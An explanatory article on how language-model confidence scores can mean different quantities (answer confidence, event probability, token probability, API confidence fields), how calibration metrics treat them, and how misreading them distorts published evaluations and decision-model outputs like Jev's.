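# Confidence scores and probabilities from language models: how the form of the question changes what the number means

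## What can a model's "confidence" number stand for?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Many users want a number beside its answers, such as 0.9 or 90%, to help them decide whether to rely on an answer, check it or pass the question to a person. This number is usually called "confidence". Researchers ask the model to write the number out (verbalized confidence), read it from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, or take it from a field that a program interface returns. The number may describe the chance of an event, the chance that an answer is right, or how solid an estimate is, and a reader who assumes the wrong meaning can misjudge a good model.

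Suppose someone asks a model whether it will rain tomorrow, requests a confidence between 0 and 1, and gets the reply "No, 0.9". The 0.9 could be the probability that "No" is correct, which would put the chance of rain at 0.1, or it could be the probability of rain itself. A person would probably find the second reading odd, because "No" doesn't fit with a 90% chance of rain. But a program that saves only the number, in a column headed "probability", will record 0.9 whichever meaning was intended.

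Psychologists dealt with this ambiguity in human judgment long before language models existed. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) distinguished two ways of asking about a question with two possible answers. In the "half-range" method, a person picks the likelier answer and then gives the chance that it is correct, which should be at least 0.5. In the "full-range" method, the experimenter fixes a statement in advance and the person gives the chance that it is true, anywhere from 0 to 1. In their running example, someone who knows that absinthe is a liqueur should give a number near 1 after choosing "liqueur" over "precious stone", but the same person should give a number near 0 for the statement "Absinthe is a precious stone".

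### Five quantities under one name

An event probability is the chance that a stated event happens or a statement is true, regardless of which answer the model gives. "Rain tomorrow: 0.1" is an example. The proposition is fixed before the model replies, so any value from 0 to 1 can be reasonable.

Answer confidence is the chance that the answer the model has just given is correct. In *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (1989), Yates, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the number stated in their quiz experiments applied to the event "The answer I chose is correct." Some prompts for language models are just as explicit. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers showed each model a question and its own earlier answer, and asked it to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). The prompt said that each class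 stood for the probability that the answer was correct. Under that prompt, a model that answers "No" to "Will it rain?" and then chooses "Almost certain" is giving rain a chance of at most 0.1.

Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event are both ordinary probabilities, but they behave differently as knowledge improves. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mathematics problem has no inherent randomness, so a perfect system would always answer it correctly with confidence 1.0. Weather is partly random however good the forecaster is. A confidence of 0.6 in the answer to a sum therefore reflects missing knowledge, while a 0.6 probability of rain tomorrow may be the best forecast anyone can make.

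Confidence can also mean how firmly someone holds an estimate of a probability or a quantity, that is, how little new evidence should move it. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with beta distributions, which are curves over the possible values of an unknown probability. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but their standard deviations are about 0.07 and 0.20. The parameters can be read as counts of past rainy and dry days in similar conditions, 30 and 20 in the first record and 3 and 2 in the second. If five dry days are added to each record, the estimate based on 50 days falls from 0.60 to 30/55, or about 0.55, while the estimate based on five days falls to 3/10. A forecaster using either record would have said "60% chance of rain" beforehand, and that figure doesn't show how much evidence was behind it.

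If the 0.9 in the rain reply is confidence in an estimate, the reader learns that the model's forecast is solid but not what the chance of rain is, except that "No" suggests it is below one half. Organizations that regularly report uncertainty take care to separate confidence from likelihood. For the United Nations climate panel, the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) bases confidence on the evidence and the degree of agreement, reserves "likelihood" for probabilities of outcomes, and states that "Confidence should not be interpreted probabilistically." It also warns against writing "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". For American intelligence analysts, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) prohibit putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, "to avoid confusion". A language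 model that replies with only a number has no such rule to follow.

Token probability is the probability that the model's output layer gives to a piece of text (a token), such as the word "No" or the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Suppose the output layer gives 0.72 to "No", 0.08 to "Yes" and the remaining 0.20 to other openings, such as "It" or "Probably". The raw token probability of "No" is 0.72, and dividing it by the total for the two permitted answers, 0.80, gives 0.9. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both versions for answer letters, but cautions that neither gives the probability of the final answer when a model writes out its reasoning first, because both come from the first token. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that length alone does not lower the score. An answer of two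 tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6, whereas multiplying them would give 0.36.

The probability a model gives a token can differ for good reason from the confidence number it writes, so the written number isn't necessarily a report of the token probability. Asked whether it will rain, a model that puts the chance at 0.4 might give 0.99 to the token "No", because "No" is clearly the better one-word answer when dry weather is more likely. Toney and Wails, in *Certain but not Probable?*, study this gap in scenarios where theory fixes the chance of each outcome, and argue that certainty about the output may be an inadequate guide there. For example, a model asked to name the result of a fair die roll can be almost certain to write "4", although the chance of a four is one in six. A low token probability, in turn, may reflect only phrasing. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized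 Confidence Scores for LLMs*, note that token probabilities are affected by grammar, word choice and the training that adapts a model to its users.

A confidence field is a number that a program interface returns under the name "confidence". Its designers choose what it means. The clearest cases come from decision models, which write no text and return probabilities over answers fixed in advance. Suppose such a model gives dry weather 0.9 and rain 0.1. In *Beveridge* (2026), which describes a family of open-weight decision models, "confidence" is the probability of the most likely option, here 0.9. Jev, a commercial decision model from the company TypeSafe, would return a confidence of 0.8 for the same two probabilities. Its documented formula, which *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) checked against returned values, rescales the top probability, so the 0.8 is not the probability of either outcome.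 In *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, He, Gao and colleagues (2026) used the option probabilities instead of the confidence field to examine how well Jev's probabilities matched reality in patient records.

### From the answer to the event

For a yes/no question, answer confidence and event probability carry the same information. The answer "Yes" is right exactly when the event happens, and "No" is right exactly when it does not. Write c for the answer confidence and p for the event probability:

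p = c if the answer is "Yes"

p = 1 − c if the answer is "No"

So "No, 0.9" converts to a 0.1 chance of rain, and "Yes, 0.9" to 0.9. The conversion requires both the word and the number, and it works only if the number is an answer confidence. Applied to an event probability, a token probability of the kind just described or a rescaled field, it gives a wrong figure that looks plausible. When the answer is "No", the gap between c and 1 − c is zero at 0.5 and grows to 0.8 at 0.9, so confusing the two causes the largest errors in a model's most decisive forecasts.

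The conversion does not work with three or more possible answers. Suppose a model is asked whether tomorrow will be dry, rainy or snowy, and it replies "Dry, 0.6", where the number is its answer confidence. The chance of dry weather is 0.6, and rain and snow share the other 0.4, so rain could have any probability from 0 to 0.4. A less confident reply can narrow the range. If the reply is "Dry, 0.4" and dry is the model's most likely option, rain and snow must add up to 0.6 with neither above 0.4, so each is between 0.2 and 0.4. No formula applied to the reported number alone can give their exact probabilities.

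The missing information has to come from the model. Lichtenstein and colleagues listed the two options for questions with n alternatives. One is to take only the top answer and its probability, which must be at least 1/n. The other is to ask for a probability for every alternative, with the probabilities summing to 1. A full set written out by a language model is called a verbalized distribution. Top-k elicitation asks for a fixed number k of guesses, each with its own probability, and leaves some probability unassigned whenever the guesses do not cover every possible answer.

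### Scoring the numbers

One wet day does not refute "No, 0.9". If the number is a sound answer confidence, about one such reply in ten should turn out wrong, and the only way to test it is to collect many replies. Yates and colleagues use rain for their example: a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 700 of them. Calibration, in general, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For answer confidence the condition is

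P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every value c that the model uses.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the departures from this condition into one figure. The evaluator sorts n answers into groups by confidence, finds the accuracy and the mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g − mean confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g. The grouping is a choice, and it matters. Yang and colleagues used 20 groups, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* used ten of equal width, and the same answers can get a different ECE under each.

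The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between a stated probability and what happened, with the outcome y coded 1 or 0:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. (Lichtenstein and colleagues give an older version that adds up the squared differences over all alternatives, which doubles the value on a yes/no question.) The values are hard to read at a glance, so the Forecasting Research Institute proposed a rescaled version in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, which is one minus the square root of the Brier score, as a percentage. The Brier score of 0.086 that it reports for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, becomes 70.6%. This is the score of someone who gives 70.6% to everything that happens and 29.4% to everything that does not, rather than the share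 of questions the superforecasters got right.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, concerns order alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random scores would achieve on average.

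Take ten replies to yes/no questions about rain, seven right and three wrong, and attach three different sets of confidences to the same ten replies. (For ECE, answers with identical confidence form a group.)

| Confidences attached to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five answers, four of them right; 0.6 on five, three of them right | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
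| 0.7 on all ten | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on the seven right answers; 0.98 on the three wrong ones | 0.30 | 0.288 | 1.00 |

For the graded scores in the top row, the group at 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.8 and the group at 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.6, so ECE is half of 0.1 plus half of zero, or 0.05. The squared differences add up to 2.05, including 0.81 from the single wrong answer at 0.9. The seven right and three wrong answers form 21 right–wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in eight pairs and ties in ten, so counting each tie as half gives 13/21.

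Each set of scores does best on one measure. The flat 0.7 has a perfect ECE but doesn't help in deciding which answer to check. Yang and colleagues likewise note that any constant score equal to the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but barely informative. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a forum post about a small benchmark, reports that this happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which ranked as the best-calibrated model on ECE alone because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy.

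The bottom row shows the reverse case, which is more misleading. A cutoff between 0.98 and 0.99 would separate every right answer from every wrong one. Read as probabilities, however, the scores are useless, since three wrong answers are each given a 98% chance of being right, and the Brier score is worse than if every answer had been given 0.5. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem, because any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. According to *Confidence Scores*, in the documentation for the scio software package, only the order matters and the scale is deliberately ignored. The order is enough for a user who wants to review the least confident tenth of a model's answers, but deciding whether the chance of rain justifies carrying an umbrella requires the probability itself.

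An AUROC is also close to meaningless without a statement of what it ranks. Evaluators of forecasts often compute it on event probabilities, as Dai and colleagues do, and it then measures whether rainy days received higher numbers than dry ones. For example, a forecaster might always give rain a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, in a place where half the days are rainy, and be right on 90% of rainy days and 90% of dry days. The AUROC on events is 0.90. If the same forecasts are converted to answer confidence, every one becomes 0.9, right or wrong, so the AUROC is 0.50. The Brier score does not change under a correct conversion, because (c − y)² is the same for the answer and the event.

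Two claims about these numbers need testing. One is that some of the failures people attribute to language models, such as poor calibration, incoherent probabilities or slowness to learn from new information, come from mistaking one quantity for another. In the rain example, someone could record the model's confidence in dry weather as its probability of rain, which would make a good forecast look bad.

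The other claim is that asking a model for a full distribution changes what it says. The prompt in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) has the model propose several possible answers, always include "None of the above", and give confidences that sum to 1. This supplies the probabilities that a single number leaves out, but the number on the leading answer, and perhaps the answer itself, may differ from what the same model would have given when asked for one answer and one number. If the form of the request has altered the reply, no conversion will recover what the model would otherwise have said, whereas a misread number can be corrected later if the original reply survives.

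## How does reading one quantity as another make a sound model look wrong?

A misread number can make a model look inaccurate, unbalanced, incoherent or unresponsive to news, depending on what the evaluator measures. The four examples below are invented, with figures that keep the arithmetic easy. In each, a model answers a yes/no question and gives its confidence in that answer. Someone then records that number as the probability of the event, without converting it when the answer is "No".

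### Four constructed examples

Suppose a model replies "No, 0.9" to the rain question on 100 days, and it rains on ten of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, because it gave rain a probability of 0.1. The squared error is 0.01 on each of the 90 dry days and 0.81 on each of the ten wet days, so the mean Brier score is 0.09. If the evaluator records 0.9 as the probability of rain, the two errors swap and the mean rises to 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5. The ECE rises from zero to 0.8.

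Reading answer confidence as the probability of the event can also make a model look biased toward "yes", because answer confidence on a yes/no question should rarely fall below 0.5. Suppose a model answers "Yes, 0.8" to 40 questions and "No, 0.8" to 60, and is right on 80% of each kind. The event then happens in 32 of the "Yes" cases and 12 of the "No" cases, or 44 in all. The correct event probabilities are 0.8 for each "Yes" and 0.2 for each "No", and their average of 0.44 matches the outcomes. The misread numbers average 0.8, so the model appears to predict "yes" every time and nearly twice as many events as occur.

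Negation offers an easy test of coherence, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to 1. Suppose a model replies "true, 0.8" to "The bridge opened before 1900" and "false, 0.8" to "The bridge did not open before 1900". Each 0.8 is the model's confidence in its answer, so its probabilities for the two statements are 0.8 and 0.2. An evaluator who reads each 0.8 as the probability of the statement gets a sum of 1.6 and wrongly concludes that the model is incoherent. The same misreading also hides real incoherence. If the model called both statements true at 0.8, its probabilities would sum to 1.6, and if it called both false at 0.8, they would sum to 0.4, but the evaluator would record 1.6 in every case.

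Suppose a model says "No, 0.9" in the morning and "Yes, 0.6" after a storm warning. The probability of rain rose from 0.1 to 0.6, but the recorded number fell from 0.9 to 0.6, so a reader who takes it for the probability of rain would think the warning made rain less likely. The fall is correct as a change in answer confidence, because the model did become less sure of its answer. A move from "No, 0.8" to "Yes, 0.8" would leave the recorded number unchanged, even though the probability of rain rose from 0.2 to 0.8. When the answer stays at "No", the recorded number moves in the opposite direction from the probability of rain, so a change from "No, 0.9" to "No, 0.7" means that rain became more likely.

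A reader can also mistake the probability of an event for confidence in an answer. If a model says "No" and gives 0.1 as the chance of rain, that reader will take 0.1 to mean very low confidence in "No".

### A published case, and how much of it disappears

Documented cases are scarce. A limited search for corrections, replies and code fixes found no published failure of a text-writing model that disappeared once someone reinterpreted the number. It did find one study in which much of the reported failure comes from reading one quantity as another, and the evidence is arithmetic from the study's own tables. The closest thing to a code fix is in the changelog of UK Government BEIS's *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a software version of a question-answering test. In December 2025 the developers changed where the program stores confidence so that calibration error would work over repeated runs, but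 they did not change what the number means.

The KalshiBench study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), gave five leading models of the time 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" answer, then for a number from 0 to 100 representing confidence "that the answer is 'yes'", which is an event probability. But the prompt then told the model to be calibrated and explained that at 70% confidence "you should be correct about 70% of the time", which describes answer confidence.

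The models handled the conflict differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-XHigh answered "no" 231 times. Under the prompt's definition, about 231 of its numbers should have been below 50, but only one was. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered "no" 191 times and gave 177 numbers below 50, so it mostly followed the definition.

Nel scored all the numbers as event probabilities and reported that GPT-5.2-XHigh had the worst calibration of the five models. In the 104 forecasts where its number was 90 or higher, the mean was 95.9 and the reported "accuracy" was 33.7%, a gap of 62 points. The accuracy column can't be counting right answers, because it adds up to 121 over all 300 questions, which is the number of events that happened, and the model got 196 answers right. So when the model answered "no" with a 95 and the event didn't happen, the scoring counted the correct answer as a miss.

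Another table in the same paper gives a very different result. Of the answers GPT-5.2-XHigh gave with above 90% confidence, 27.7% were wrong, so about 72% were right and the gap is about 24 points. This table appears to use answer confidence, because Claude's raw numbers average about 44 but the table gives its average confidence as 73.8%, which is the result of subtracting every number below 50 from 100. As long as the number agrees with the answer, this conversion works whether the model gave an event probability or an answer confidence, because "no, 5" in the first sense and "no, 95" in the second both become 95.

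The published averages also allow an approximate recalculation of the Brier score. With c for answer confidence and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, expanding the square gives, for GPT-5.2-XHigh,

Brier = mean(c²) − 2 × mean(c × y) + mean(y) ≈ 0.662 − 2 × 0.534 + 0.653 ≈ 0.25

The model performed about as well as a simple baseline that gives every question the overall rate of "yes" outcomes, 40%. The baseline would score 0.24, but the model's reported score was 0.433, which made it look far worse.

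| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Reported ECE | Mean answer confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 |

The last column is a floor for the ECE on answer confidence, since an average of absolute gaps can't be smaller than the overall gap. By this measure GPT-5.2-XHigh is no longer the most overconfident model. Nel's claim that extended reasoning worsens calibration becomes weaker but doesn't vanish, because the three models that the study describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning still have the three largest gaps. (Five models from five developers are not much of a test of what reasoning does.)

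Models can also be overconfident even when their numbers are read correctly. GPT-5.2-XHigh's mean answer confidence was 80.1%, but it was right 65.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 20 events an average probability of 94.6%, and 14 of them happened. Claude mostly used the number as the prompt defined it, so misreading probably doesn't explain that gap.

An evaluator can avoid this trouble by stating how confidences are converted into probabilities. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, a model selects an answer and gives one confidence. The logarithmic score uses that confidence if the answer is right and one minus the confidence if it is wrong. This is correct for yes/no questions but too generous when there are three options. If the options are dry, rain and snow, and a model answers "dry" with confidence 0.6 before a snowy day, it is scored as if it had given snow a probability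 of 0.4, even though rain and snow share that 0.4.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark of football forecasts, collects probabilities for a home win, draw and away win separately from an overall confidence rating. The probabilities showed no consistent bias. The rating was good at identifying the better forecasts. The outcome forecast as most likely came true in 49.8% of matches in the lowest confidence group and 73.1% in the highest. But the rating was "not a calibrated probability of correctness", so someone who had only the rating and read it as a probability could have wrongly reported that the forecasts were poorly calibrated.

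### Studies of updating

Mistakes about updating are harder to detect because the evaluator compares two numbers, and each may need its own conversion. EvolveCast tests whether models revise their forecasts when news arrives. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) made 1,613 pairs, each with a question from the forecasting site Metaculus and a news item. They ran six small open models, of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, with and without the news, and compared each change in a model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast.

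One of Yuan and colleagues' two prompts asks for a "confidence score" from 1 to 10. Despite its name, the score is a coarse estimate of the event's probability, with 1 labeled "Extremely unlikely", 5 "Neutral (50-50 chance)" and 10 "Almost certain", so it needs no reversal when the model expects a "no". They normalize the score to between 0 and 1 but give no formula. Dividing by ten would turn a 5 into 0.5, which matches its label, but rescaling so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1 would turn it into 0.44.

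The other prompt asks only for "Yes" or "No", and the confidence is the average token probability of the generated answer. Yuan and colleagues define a model's belief as the probability of "Yes", so a "No" would need the conversion, and they don't describe one for this readout. Without it, a model that moved from "No" at 0.95 to "Yes" at 0.95 would appear unchanged, but nothing in the paper shows that they left it out. In a side experiment on the smallest reasoning model, they grouped several sampled answers and explicitly used the probability of "Yes". Agreement with the crowd's direction hardly changed (0.247, against 0.252 for the ordinary readout). Even with the conversion, the token probability of "No" could stay near 1 while the chance of the event doubled.

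The crowd's side of the comparison has a gap of its own. The reference value is

h = σ(log₂(P / 0.5)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

and P is the probability that the crowd gave to the outcome that turned out to be correct. For an event that did not happen, P is the probability of "No", so it falls when the crowd comes to think the event more likely. Yuan and colleagues do not state how they lined this up with the model's probability of "Yes". The formula also compresses the scale at the top: a crowd probability of 0.9 becomes 0.70, and certainty becomes 0.73. A model in exact agreement with the crowd at 0.9 would therefore be 0.2 away from the reference, which makes the results on the size of updates hard to interpret.

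On both readouts, the models changed their forecasts too little and matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) in only 21% to 35% of cases. Yuan and colleagues then dropped the numbers and asked directly whether the news should move the forecast "Up" or "Down" or leave it "Still". The best model agreed with the crowd in 49% of cases, compared with 34% for the same model with the 1-to-10 score. Some of the apparent failure to update therefore came from asking for two numbers and subtracting them. The rest can't come from misreading the model's number, because the model gave none, but a misaligned crowd reference would affect this test too. EvolveCast gives an incomplete account of its conversions, but it is not a documented case of misreading.

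*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) offers a closer parallel to the constructed storm example. It used questions with open answers to test whether language models obey the rule that evidence against a hypothesis H should lower its probability. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o received the questions first without evidence and then with various kinds of evidence, some of it altered to conflict with the truth. The paper compared the average confidence in the two conditions as if it were P(H) and P(H | E).

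But the confidence applies to whichever answer the model has just given, and the evidence can change that answer. For example, a model might answer A with confidence 0.85 and then, after reading a passage that contradicts A, answer B with confidence 0.83. The confidence has barely changed, but the probability of A has fallen to at most 0.17. On science questions from the SciQ dataset, conflicting evidence lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's mean confidence from 0.851 to 0.827 and its accuracy from 67% to 57%, so at least a tenth of the answers must have changed. On school mathematics problems, the model's confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

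Kim and colleagues concluded that models respond inconsistently to evidence meant to disconfirm their answers, with only GPT-4o's written confidence falling significantly. They may be right, but their averages can't settle it, because a model can report high confidence whether it keeps its original answer despite the evidence or switches to a new one because of it. Testing the conclusion requires the model to give the probability of its original answer again after reading the evidence. Nearly all the original answers to the mathematics problems were wrong, so it isn't clear that the altered evidence should have lowered confidence in them.

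*Same Answer, Different Confidence* requires the confidence number and the correctness label to refer to the same model answer. The researchers deliberately broke this rule in a test of token scores. When they scored the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, in the context where the model had written its answer, the token score fell by 0.458 on average. A reader who mistook the lower score for the model's confidence in its own answer would have concluded that the model had little confidence in it.

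### Overconfidence that survives a correct reading

Much of the overconfidence measured in language models does not come from misreading, because the prompts state what the number means. The main prompt in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* asks for a best guess and "the probability that it is correct". Across five open models and four sets of questions, the written confidence had a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.433. Converting the confidence to another quantity would not reduce this error, because the confidence and the correctness label already refer to the same answer.

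*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories how confident they were in their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models routinely gave 90 to 100 but were right much less often than that. Some of this gap can come from grading, because a right answer that the grader marks wrong looks like overconfidence. A provisional re-grading reduced the number of wrong answers, and the share of them with confidence above 80 fell to about half. A substantial number of confident errors still remained under every scoring the paper tried.

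In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model selected open conjectures in geometric analysis and gave the probability that it would solve each one. The mean over 87 problems was 0.617, but it solved only nine, or about 10%. All the probabilities were at least 0.5, a pattern that also appears when a model's confidence in its answer is misread as its probability of success. But even if every number were the chance of failure, the mean chance of success would be 0.383, still almost four times the actual rate. The probabilities were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714, than for estimating how many the model would solve.

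Sometimes a model's probabilities really are incoherent. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2, now an old model, for the percentage chance that various events would happen, and then for the chance that they wouldn't. The averages were 0.25 and 0.60, which add up to about 0.86. Misreading answer confidence as probability can't readily explain this total, because two answer confidences of at least 0.5 would sum to at least 1. The model tended to give low probabilities to whatever statement it received.

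That bias made the model look better than it was. Most events in the dataset did not happen, so low numbers scored well, and PaLM 2's Brier score of 0.122 beat the 0.133 of a prediction market among Google employees. Pratt and colleagues then gave events that happened and events that didn't equal weight in the average. With that weighting, the market scored better, at 0.175 to the model's 0.196.

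## What does the "confidence" returned by a decision model measure?

A decision model returns a probability for each answer that the developer listed in advance, so it is clear which answer a number like 0.9 refers to. Many of these models also return a confidence field, which a developer can easily mistake for one of those probabilities.

TypeSafe launched Jev, the best-known of these models, on September 15, 2026. It calls Jev a "System One" model, after Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. The programmer Willison (2026) prefers the term "decision model" in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*. A request contains a "state", such as a customer's message, and one or more questions about it. TypeSafe has not published the design, but Hume (2026) probed Jev with 10,000 requests. *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked* describes a model that reads the probabilities directly from its internal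 representations instead of writing them out.

TypeSafe's *Introduction* lists three types of question, and only two of them return a confidence field. ("Noul" is short for Bernoulli, the distribution of a single yes/no event.)

| Question type | Task | Returned values |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Pick one option from a list | The chosen option, a probability for each option, confidence |
| Score | Place the state on ordered levels | A score, a probability for each level, confidence |
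| Noul | Judge whether a statement is true | The probability of "yes" |

TypeSafe's quick-start example, which the unofficial Japanese guide *Jev 図解ガイド* reproduces, uses all three on a message from a customer who has spent three days trying to connect a payment account. Asked which team should handle the message, Jev gives "technical" 0.840, "billing" 0.159 and "sales" 0.001, with a confidence of 0.596. It scores the customer's frustration at 1.035 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a confidence of 0.842. It gives a Noul value of 0.999 to the statement that the message is urgent.

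The Noul value is an event probability, and the 0.840 is Jev's answer confidence for "technical". The score is an average level. In an example from Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), a restaurant review gets 0.69 for "Mixed" (level 1) and 0.31 for "Positive" (level 2), so the score is 1 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.31 = 1.31. The other two numbers, 0.596 and 0.842, are not probabilities of anything in the request.

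Other developers quickly built similar models. Willison mentions Kev, a family of three models built on the open Qwen 3.5 models. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) had compared 21 systems on 534 decisions by September 20, including some ordinary language models, one of which, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had a better calibration score than Jev. Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight model whose version 1.1 came out in October, accepts the same kinds of question as Jev. *NOT JEV*, an imitation that runs in a web browser, comes with a warning that its probabilities cover only the listed options. Those options share all the probability even if the right answer is missing, so Jevals recommends adding an "other" option.

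### From the top probability to the confidence field

The most thorough check of the field is by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, who used Jev and the Decider to grade texts against written criteria. They report that TypeSafe describes the field as computed from how the probabilities are spread, without an exact formula. An interactive demo approximates it for three options as (3 × p_max − 1) / 2, where p_max is the largest probability. For K options the formula becomes

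confidence = (K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1)

The largest of K probabilities can't be below 1/K. Subtracting this minimum from p_max and dividing by the largest possible difference gives (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K). Multiplying the top and bottom by K gives the formula. The result is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

Across 3,414 of Jev's Choice answers, the returned confidence field differed from the formula by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.0225. Rounding to two decimals would not produce differences that large, so the formula is a close approximation, not the exact rule. The Decider's Choice field matches the formula to within the precision of computer arithmetic. Neither model's Score field follows the formula. For Jev's, half the differences exceeded 0.10 and the largest was 0.46. Noul has no confidence field, so Rao and Callison-Burch calculated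 one as 2 × |P(yes) − 0.5|, which is the same formula with K = 2. Noul values of 0.1 and 0.9 therefore both have a confidence of 0.8.

Developers often set a cutoff on the field and send everything below it to a person or a larger model. Turning the formula round shows what top probability a cutoff c demands:

p_max = (1 + (K − 1) × c) / K

| Number of options | Top probability needed for a confidence of 0.6 | Top probability needed for a confidence of 0.8 |
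|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 255 (Jev's maximum) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

If the probabilities are calibrated, a confidence cutoff of 0.8 allows answers with up to a 10% chance of error on a two-option question and up to 18% on a ten-option question. A developer who wants the same maximum risk on every question needs a different cutoff for each number of options, or a single cutoff on p_max.

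Adding options can also raise the confidence value when the probabilities of the original options stay the same. Suppose Jev gives one of two options a probability of 0.8, which makes the confidence 0.60. The developer then adds "other", as Jevals recommends, and Jev gives it a probability of zero. The top probability is still 0.8, but the confidence rises to 0.70. With eight unused options, it would be 0.78.

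The gap between the two numbers is

p_max − confidence = (1 − p_max) / (K − 1)

This is never negative, so under the formula the field can't exceed the top probability. Someone who reads the field as answer confidence will therefore think a calibrated model is underconfident. For example, on two-option questions, a calibrated model's answers with a top probability of 0.75 have a confidence of 0.50 but are right 75% of the time.

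The confidence field and the top probability are nearly equal when there are many options. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that answers Jev put at 0.6 to 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. The messages fell into 77 categories. If Jev chose among all 77 in a single question, the two numbers would differ by about half a percentage point in that range, so confusing them could not explain the shortfall.

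### An example that the formula does not fit

For the quick-start example, the formula gives (3 × 0.840 − 1) / 2 = 0.76, but the printed confidence is 0.596. This difference of 0.164 is about seven times the largest difference that Rao and Callison-Burch found.

A measure that uses all three probabilities comes much closer. (The comparison that follows is new arithmetic on the printed figures. It does not come from TypeSafe or from Rao and Callison-Burch.) Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

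H = −Σ p_i × ln(p_i)

It is the average surprise at the outcome, where the surprise at an outcome of probability p is ln(1/p). Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln(K), when all K are equally likely. Dividing by the maximum puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 turns a measure of spread into a measure of concentration:

confidence = 1 − H / ln(K)

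For the quick-start probabilities, H ≈ 0.146 + 0.292 + 0.007 ≈ 0.446, and ln(3) ≈ 1.099, so the confidence is about 0.594. Rounding can explain the remaining difference of 0.002, since probabilities of 0.8402, 0.1591 and 0.0007 would round to the same three figures and give 0.596.

The sum of the squared probabilities, about 0.731, is another candidate besides entropy. Putting it in place of p_max in the first formula gives (3 × 0.731 − 1) / 2 ≈ 0.596, which matches the reported confidence without allowing for rounding. One example isn't enough to decide between the two, and the Score answer in the same response can't be used as a second because the guide gives its confidence but not its probabilities.

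Neither the squares formula nor the entropy formula fits the answers that Rao and Callison-Burch collected. A three-option answer split 0.9, 0.1 and 0 has a confidence of 0.85 under the top-probability formula, 0.73 under the squares formula and 0.70 under the entropy formula, and they would have noticed gaps of that size. TypeSafe may have changed the calculation after writing the quick start, or the example may not have been a real response. The version name doesn't show which explanation is right, because the example requests only "jev-latest" and the study's requests to Jev did not name a fixed version either.

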